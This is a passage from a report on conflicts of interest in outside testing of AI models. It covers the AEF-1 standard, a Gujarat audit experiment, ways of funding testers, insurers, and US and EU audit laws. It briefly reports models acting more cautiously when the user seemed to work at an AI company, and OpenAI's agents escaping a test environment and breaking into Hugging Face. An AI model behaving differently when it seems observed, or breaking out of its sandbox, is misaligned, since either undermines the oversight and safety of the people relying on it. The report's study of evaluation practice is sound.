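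Medicine offers the best evidence that a sponsor's interest can change results across a whole field. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, reviewed studies comparing industry-sponsored trials of drugs and devices with other trials. The sponsored trials more often reported results and conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. Standard checks for poor study design didn't explain the difference, so a reader looking for obvious flaws would often have found none. A sponsor can get a better result by, for example, comparing its drug with a weak alternative or measuring the outcome on which it does best. A hardening vendor has the same choices when it picks a baseline and a test set. The size of the effect in medicine doesn't carry over to AI, because the products, tests and incentives all differ, and an average over many trials can't show that any particular one is wrong.

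### AEF-1 and its critics

The main attempt to set rules for these ties is AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Other founding members include METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

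Much of AEF-1 concerns evaluators' working conditions. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need sufficient access to the model, computing power and time, and they must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. They complete a checklist so that readers can see which conditions a test met. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before release, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. It narrowed its assessment and in the end got four, as NPR reports. SecureBio didn't get more time by using the checklist, but readers can judge how far to rely on the result.

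Four provisions deal with conflicts of interest:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The "system provider", meaning the company whose system is under test, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that bear on the evaluation.
- **Ownership (section 2.4(3)).** The evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including a stake that one of the provider's competitors holds in the evaluator.
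- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor at the same time.

Only the provision on control rules anything out. The others leave readers to decide what a tie means. The phrase "system provider" is ambiguous for a hardened model, because the developer trained the model and the vendor changed it, so a buyer who uses these questions should ask them about both companies.

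Bak-Coleman, a researcher who is mapping industry ties in academic AI research, criticized the Forum in two blog posts at the end of 2026. After the first, people involved in the project sent him AEF-1 to explain how they protect independence. His second post was about the loopholes in AEF-1.

His best objection is to the word "simultaneously" in the employment question. An evaluator who left the provider last month, just finished consulting for it, or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. METR answered no in its Anthropic assessment despite the job talks. Bak-Coleman also points to a former OpenAI employee who contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI, and to a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included one of its models. Scientific journals have dealt with this for years. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests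 from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

Adding a period of years and a question about job offers to the checklist would easily close this gap. Readers know about the job talks because METR disclosed them separately, which the checklist did not require. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same checklist answer without disclosing the talks.

The second gap is that section 2.2 doesn't stop a provider's rival from controlling its evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, because OpenAI isn't the provider in that case. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire doesn't show such control, but if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under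 discussion may join the debate but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Other ties are harder to write rules for. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the AI company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. A general duty to disclose conflicts arguably would, but only if the brother recognised these ties as conflicts, and he would have a strong incentive not to.

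The father's charity is an example of Bak-Coleman's broader complaint. In his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that those charities fund evaluation organisations, and that staff move between all three. He borrows METR's own policy test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. Then he asks how people would react if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

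The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, and he says he cares about legitimacy as well as actual influence. It is much weaker as evidence of bias. His diagrams show who has paid or employed whom, but he identifies no finding that an evaluator changed. It is also unclear which way any bias would run. Many of these charities give money because their donors fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator hoping for another grant might just as easily exaggerate a danger as play it down. In either case, readers would need to know about the donors' shares.

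The AI Evaluator Forum had partly answered him before he wrote. Its open letter from September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), insists that "frontier AI companies" should not own or govern embedded evaluators. The plural naturally reads as covering rivals as well as the company under assessment. The letter also rules out both payment that depends on the findings and "other significant commercial business" with these companies. Accenture's work for Anthropic seems to fail the latter condition. The letter calls for funding that continues even after an unflattering report. But it applies only to embedded evaluations, is not binding, and does not settle whether a small investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire amounts to ownership.

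A more practical defence is that few people can do the work. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A ban on all past ties could therefore leave the work to people who don't know how to do it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too, which would widen the choice a little. The shortage is a reason not to ban ties, but it doesn't excuse leaving them undisclosed, since having evaluators declare their ties from the past four years excludes nobody.

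Removing an evaluator's need for access to the next model would take a different source of money or a legal right to test, and no form can provide either. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, is one of the proposals for a common fund.

### What vendors are well placed to test

A vendor's own tests are still useful to a buyer, despite the many possible conflicts of interest. The vendor's engineers know which behaviours they tried to change, where the training was difficult and which attacks nearly worked. They can test every version as they build it and fix a fault the same afternoon. Outside testers often arrive at the end, with 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do.

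Confidentiality is also a real concern. A vendor's collection of working attacks is valuable to competitors and useful to criminals, and a customer may not want more outsiders than necessary to see its records. Testing in-house avoids both problems.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, takes a similar view of safety testing in general. Internal teams do the main assessments, and outsiders may then confirm the results, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate". This arrangement favours the Forum's members because they would decide when outside work was appropriate. But outside critics of self-assessment don't usually want companies to stop testing either. In comments to the US government included in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, IBM argued that every organisation deploying AI should first assess the potential for harm in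 its own intended use, with auditable records of that process for high-risk uses.

A vendor also has a reputation to protect. If its hardened model sends a customer's payroll file to a stranger, other customers may leave, so inflating a score is risky over the long run. But that risk depends on people noticing the failure and tracing it to the vendor, which may not happen with a prompt injection. The deployer might blame its own tools or the original developer, and might prefer to keep the incident quiet. Concern for reputation probably discourages gross exaggeration more than it discourages lenient grading.

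A vendor's report deserves more trust where it discloses a failure in the vendor's own product, or a drawback that makes the product less attractive, because the vendor gains little by exaggerating these. A precise list of what the vendor didn't test is valuable for the same reason. The buyer should spend its limited budget for outside tests on the claims that help sell the product.

### Checklist for a buyer

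Ask these questions about the vendor, about anyone else who tested the model, and about the individuals who did the work:

- **Own work:** Did the tester train or adjust any part of the system? If so, how many versions did it try, and which test items did it remove after seeing the results?
- **Diagnosis and cure:** Does the tester also sell the fix? If so, did it use the same attacks, attempts and grader before and after?
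- **Ownership:** Who owned or funded the tester on the date of the test, including competitors of the vendor and of the original developer?
- **Benchmark:** Who wrote the test and paid for it, and which companies saw the items in advance?
- **Future work:** Does the tester have other business with the vendor or developer, or rely on either for free access?
- **People:** In the past four years, has anyone on the test worked for, consulted for, held shares in or discussed a job with these companies or their competitors? Do close relatives hold shares?
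- **Missing results:** Did the vendor commission other tests, and could it have kept this one private?

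## Choosing who does the checking and who pays

A buyer who finds a conflict of interest can sometimes remove it by changing who hires the tester. The best evidence that this works comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

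### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to take readings and reports to the factory and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 factories a year, and risked losing their certificate for filing an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

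Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor found. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

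The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories that had kept the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges'.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

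Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual spread between factories. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

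Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at once, so there was no randomised comparison. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing the work if nobody checked it, and a randomly assigned auditor can't take readings for a fee that doesn't cover the cost. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

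### What carries over to AI models

A vendor that hires its own tester is in the same position as the factory, and a tester hoping for another contract is in the same position as the auditor. Spot checks may be easier for AI than for pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second tester can load the same model version, send it the same prompts and regrade the first tester's saved answers.

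People dispute what an AI test should measure, whereas Gujarat had a standard way to measure airborne particles and a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. For a hardened model, nobody has settled which attacks it must withstand, how many attempts the attacker gets or what counts as a failure. Spot checks can catch false results, but a lenient tester can choose easy attacks and report every result truthfully, and a second tester who repeats those attacks will confirm the high score. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit.

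Factories and models can also behave differently during an inspection. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the day. Krywko describes a Transluce study in which researchers kept the task the same but changed who appeared to be asking. Leading models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effect was small on average, but it means an AI tester has to make the test look like ordinary use as well as keep its date secret.

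Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year. AI evaluators are scarcer, and they need time to learn a system before they can test it well. For audits that require such learning, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for longer than a year.

The Gujarat factories cut their pollution when an honest report could have serious consequences for them. A vendor likewise has little reason to respond to an honest score unless a bad score means a refund or a lost contract.

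### Who hires, pays and dismisses the checker

| Checker | Who selects it | Who pays | Who can get rid of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor working for the vendor | vendor | vendor | vendor |
| Auditor working for the buyer | buyer | buyer | buyer |
| Assessor from a pooled fund | the fund | AI companies, through the fund | the fund |
| Nonprofit living on donations | the company that grants access | donors | donors, by not renewing; the company, by ending access |
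| Government institute | government | taxpayers | government |
| Licensed private verifier | usually the developer, from a list | usually the developer | the developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence |
| Insurer | the company buying cover | the same company, through premiums | the same company, at renewal |

An auditor working for the vendor may hope for more business, and credit ratings offer some evidence that this matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

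Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded assessment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, in the same announcement, calls pooled or government funding the better long-term solution.

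A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that Anthropic expects evaluators not to hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Presumably Anthropic thinks an evaluator can accept a fee without depending on it. That is reasonable for a consultancy with clients in many industries, but much less so for a small firm that gets half its income from one developer.

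Contract terms can reduce the harm when the vendor pays the checker. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance, so that a client couldn't withhold the fee after seeing a poor rating. The client could still choose a different agency next time.

A buyer who hires the auditor has a better reason to want the truth, at least before signing the contract. Afterwards, the manager who chose the vendor may prefer not to hear that the choice was a mistake. If a regulator requires the buyer to submit a test report, the buyer is in the same position as the Gujarat factory. A regulator should therefore not treat a report as independent merely because the customer commissioned it.

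Several kinds of company compete for this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August, CNBC reports. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* names Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also invests in model developers, as the lead investor. Vals AI says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. A buyer should ask how much of that revenue comes from companies whose models it ranks.

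The main drawback of buyer-commissioned tests is cost. If ten banks buy the same hardened model, they may pay for ten similar tests, and the smallest bank probably can't afford one. The banks could jointly hire one tester for the model and then each test their own tools and data.

### Pooled funds

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a larger version of that idea in Tech Policy Press in 2025. Leading AI companies would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. The share might be 0.05%, or about $10–50 million each for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

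This comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement, since the company under test controls neither the choice of assessor nor the fee. But the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that companies would keep paying into a fund whose assessments embarrassed them. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to be started by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that the assessors would examine. Unless contributions were compulsory, an unhappy member could leave.

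The formula also wouldn't suit hardening vendors, which spend far less on data centres than developers do. A fund for their products would need another source of money, such as a small fee on each hardening contract.

### Donations, and the tie to effective altruism

In the meantime, philanthropy pays for many of the best-known outside evaluations. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures don't show how much METR's yearly budget has grown. The commitments do exceed what METR had hoped for in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which said that each of its three main programmes could use around $5 million in 2026.

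METR can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, which is stricter than its earlier policy. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post, *Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

METR also took no payment from OpenAI for one of its most prominent investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain what had happened. METR had no fee to protect when it wrote its report, but OpenAI still invited the investigators, and a company can invite someone else next time even if donations fund the work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts are concerned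 that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

More funding doesn't immediately lead to more evaluators, either. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them now have desks and internal access at Anthropic. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. By that standard, METR could cover only a handful of large developers at once.

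Donors also choose which risks get attention. METR studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI. A bank that wants to know whether its customer-service model leaks account details will probably have to pay for its own test.

Critics have a more political complaint about who funds and staffs the leading evaluators. Curi reports that some people at METR have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board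 after the investigation had ended.

The marriage is a specific tie that readers can weigh. The complaint about effective altruism is vaguer, because sharing a movement's concerns doesn't make someone's measurements wrong. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy, which has roots in the movement, and The Pew Charitable Trusts, which doesn't. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has long supported effective altruism. Evaluators with similar training and donors may still choose the same threats and overlook the same faults, so if two of them agree, a buyer has less confirmation than if the second were, say, a university security laboratory with other funders.

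### Government institutes and licensed verifiers

A government institute can take the decision away from the company. Hashim argues in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. An institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute needs no fees from developers and can keep classified attack methods secret. But it answers to ministers, who may want to attract AI companies or buy their products. It also has no obvious reason to test every vendor's retrained model for every bank.

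Public inspectors aren't automatically reliable, either. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because people thought government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits.

Under Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, summarises the argument that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and write rules that soon go out of date, whereas competing specialists can keep their standards current. A bill in Congress and several state laws use versions of Hadfield's idea.

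Supporters also expect licensing to create a profession. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that licensing would attract engineers, auditors and security researchers to work outside the companies that now employ most of the experts. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft language for the federal bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

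AI Frontiers objects that most of these plans would still let developers select and pay the verifier. Competition would then favour the most lenient verifier. The Gujarat experiment supports this objection fairly well, since the auditors there already had licences they could lose. Licensing may keep out incompetent firms, but the experiment suggests that a regulator should also assign the verifier, set the fee and check a sample of the work.

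### Insurers

The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An auditor who passes a dangerous model might lose some reputation, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay claims. Suppose a bank wants cover for a prompt-injection attack that would cost $5 million. If the insurer puts the yearly chance at 4%, it expects to pay $200,000 a year. A test showing that hardening has halved the risk would justify a premium about $100,000 lower. If the test was too lenient, the insurer loses that money, so it has a reason to examine the test's attacks and grader.

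Insurers have promoted safety before. The fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) explains why an insurer may care more about safety than its customers do. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, so its owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it.

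AI is much harder to inspect than a house. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurers had a similar problem. Their market took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then they had no way to verify their customers' security. They learned to charge for the risk but did little to reduce it. Many companies also hid cyberattacks to protect their reputation, as another LawAI post notes, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost.

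Insurers may even prefer not to check their clients' systems for weaknesses. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes how one cyber insurance business reasoned that an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it could face a negligence claim. Clients fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute.

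Some insurers would rather avoid covering AI systems than inspect them. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. One reason for caution is that a single flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly unrelated. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests covering the largest losses with catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance, collect regular payments, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs.

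Another weakness is that insurers care only about losses that lead to claims. A hardened model that wrongly refuses thousands of poor customers might cost its insurer nothing. Some research on insurance also comes from people with a commercial interest in it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists an author email address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it states that the company didn't fund the research.

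Insurance probably can't replace independent testers soon, because insurers would need the testers' results to set premiums. But an insurer could hire the tester directly. The tester would then work for the party that loses money if a model wrongly passes, which isn't the case under the vendor-paid audit or the licensing plans.

### Arranging a test for one purchase

A buyer can act without waiting for a national fund or a new law. A bank buying a hardened model, for example, could list three or four acceptable testers, pick one by lot, and pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the score. The vendor could contribute to the cost, but the bank should write the list, because testers who rely on the vendor's recommendations would have a reason to be lenient.

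The bank could then pay someone else to regrade a random fifth of the saved answers. Suppose the tester ran 300 attacks and wrongly recorded ten failures as passes. The chance that a random sample of 60 answers includes at least one of the ten is

$$1-\frac{\binom{290}{60}}{\binom{300}{60}}\approx 90\%.$$

With only three wrong entries, the chance would be about 49%, but three errors in 300 would change the failure rate by just one percentage point.

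Paying testers for accuracy needs more care here than it did in Gujarat. If the bank pays a bonus when two testers find the same failure rate, both will tend to choose familiar attacks with predictable results. The bonus should depend only on whether the second grader confirms the recorded answers. The bank should also reserve part of the budget for the second tester to try new attacks, since regrading the first tester's answers can't reveal attacks that nobody tried.

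## Finding out what the law requires

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires an outside test of a model just because a vendor has hardened it, so a bank that picks its testers by lot does so by choice. The one compulsory yearly audit, in Illinois, covers only the largest developers and starts in 2028. Vendors face more risk from older laws on false advertising, which already apply to them.

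Summaries of these laws often describe drafts, so buyers should check them against the signed text. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints a signed California law beneath a summary of an earlier bill, under which a new commission would have supervised AI verifiers. The signed law assigns that supervision to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces several versions of another California law, and in the older ones the rules start in 2027 instead of 2029.

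| Measure | Who it covers | Outside check | Independence | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | developers with a model above $10^{26}$ operations and revenue above $500 million | yearly audit from 2028 | no financial interest in either direction; fee can't depend on the result | summary and redacted report | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
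| New York RAISE Act | developers of about the same size, from 2027 | no compulsory audit | no auditor rule | developer's safety framework | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | auditors who check AI controls for compliance with state law | no duty to have an audit; auditors must register from 2029 | no self-review; no job talks during the audit | auditor's details and procedures | removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
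| California SB 813 | auditors who want state designation | voluntary; criteria due by 2028 | no dependence on the company; fee can't depend on the result | designation criteria | loss of designation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | the Act requires testing; the Code adds outside evaluators | independent and suitably qualified | summaries, where necessary | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
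| White House Accord | six companies | a promise to use an outside auditor | "independent", without a definition | no commitment | none |

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

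The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mainly requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack carried out without human supervision. An auditor could probably check compliance without prompting the model. The report will be of little help to a bank worried about leaked account details.

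The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. But the Act forbids a fee that depends on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI, because the rule doesn't cover stakes held by the developer's rivals. It's less clear whether Accenture's contract to promote Anthropic's tools would bar it from auditing Anthropic, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and a court could read it as covering only shares and similar holdings.

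Auditors get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and any other material they reasonably need. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, which readers can check against the public record.

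A first violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. From 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts, and the state's emergency management agency can fine it $1,000 a day if the statement is missing or false. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws, so a customer who relied on a poor audit would need another legal basis for a claim.

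New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles a California law, SB 53, that has applied since the start of 2026. Both make large developers publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they use outside assessors. But neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer in New York decides how much outside assessment to promise, and its main legal risk is failing to publish the framework or breaking its promises.

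### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who do the checking, but neither requires a developer, vendor or deployer to hire them.

AB 1405 creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. The requirement applies to firms of any size.

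Its independence rules are considerably stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't take the work if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. That wording fits Accenture's promotional contract much better. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the company while they audit it, which would have ruled out METR's evaluator if METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit. They also can't work on an audit if they held a responsible role in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that ban. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

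The state will publish each auditor's procedures, with trade secrets removed. The audit report goes to the company that ordered it, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in access. A buyer should ask for the whole report, since a vendor could quote the favourable findings and leave out the gaps.

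SB 813 allows the state to designate "independent verification organizations", a much weaker version of the licensed verifiers Hadfield proposed. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, and they must not depend on those companies for their operations or management. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary.

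Designation could still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Retraining a model is a modification, so a hardening vendor might pay for such an audit as partial protection against lawsuits, and would then prefer a lenient verifier.

### The White House Accord

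On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee.

The signatories promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They don't define "independent" or promise to publish the auditor's findings. The auditor reports to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord is not a law and doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards.

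The Accord probably doesn't excuse a signatory from the Illinois audit either. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if the federal text requires equivalent outside audits and incident reports. The Accord contains no incident-reporting duty, and none of its terms are mandatory.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, to document their models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and red-team them and document the results. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

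The Act lets a provider do this testing itself. The requirement for outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to test their riskiest models internally and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none. The second exception could be important because there are so few evaluators. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

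Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test models itself. It can demand access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Those experts must be independent of *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which closes the gap concerning rivals that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

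### When a hardening vendor becomes a provider

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can become a provider under the AI Act. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set an indicative test based on computing power. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}},$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training. The new provider's duties then cover only its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case they are broader.

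Enkrypt AI's job on the small DeepSeek model shows how far ordinary hardening falls below that line. The model has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained the Llama model underneath it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the original run needed about

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) \approx 7.2\times10^{23}$$

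operations. A third of that is $2.4\times10^{23}$.

Enkrypt AI used 51,000 prompts. Suppose that each prompt and its answer came to 2,000 tokens, and that the company went through the set three times. That makes about 306 million tokens, and

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (3.06\times10^{8}) \approx 1.5\times10^{19}$$

operations, about 16,000 times too few to make Enkrypt AI a provider.

Reinforcement learning takes more computing power because the model has to generate its own attempts. A million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, at about eight operations per parameter per token, would still use nearly 200 times less computing than the threshold. If a vendor can't find out or estimate how much computing went into the original model, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic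 risk. Both hypothetical jobs would fall below even the lower figure.

Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's safety. Enkrypt AI claims that a modification using little computing power cut harmful information by 99%. If so, a badly done modification using the same amount could presumably make a model much less safe, and the vendor still wouldn't become a provider.

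The AI Act does reach some vendors through its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as one that decides who gets a loan. Once those rules apply, a company that supplies components or services for such a system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. A lender could use that duty to ask for a vendor's test records.

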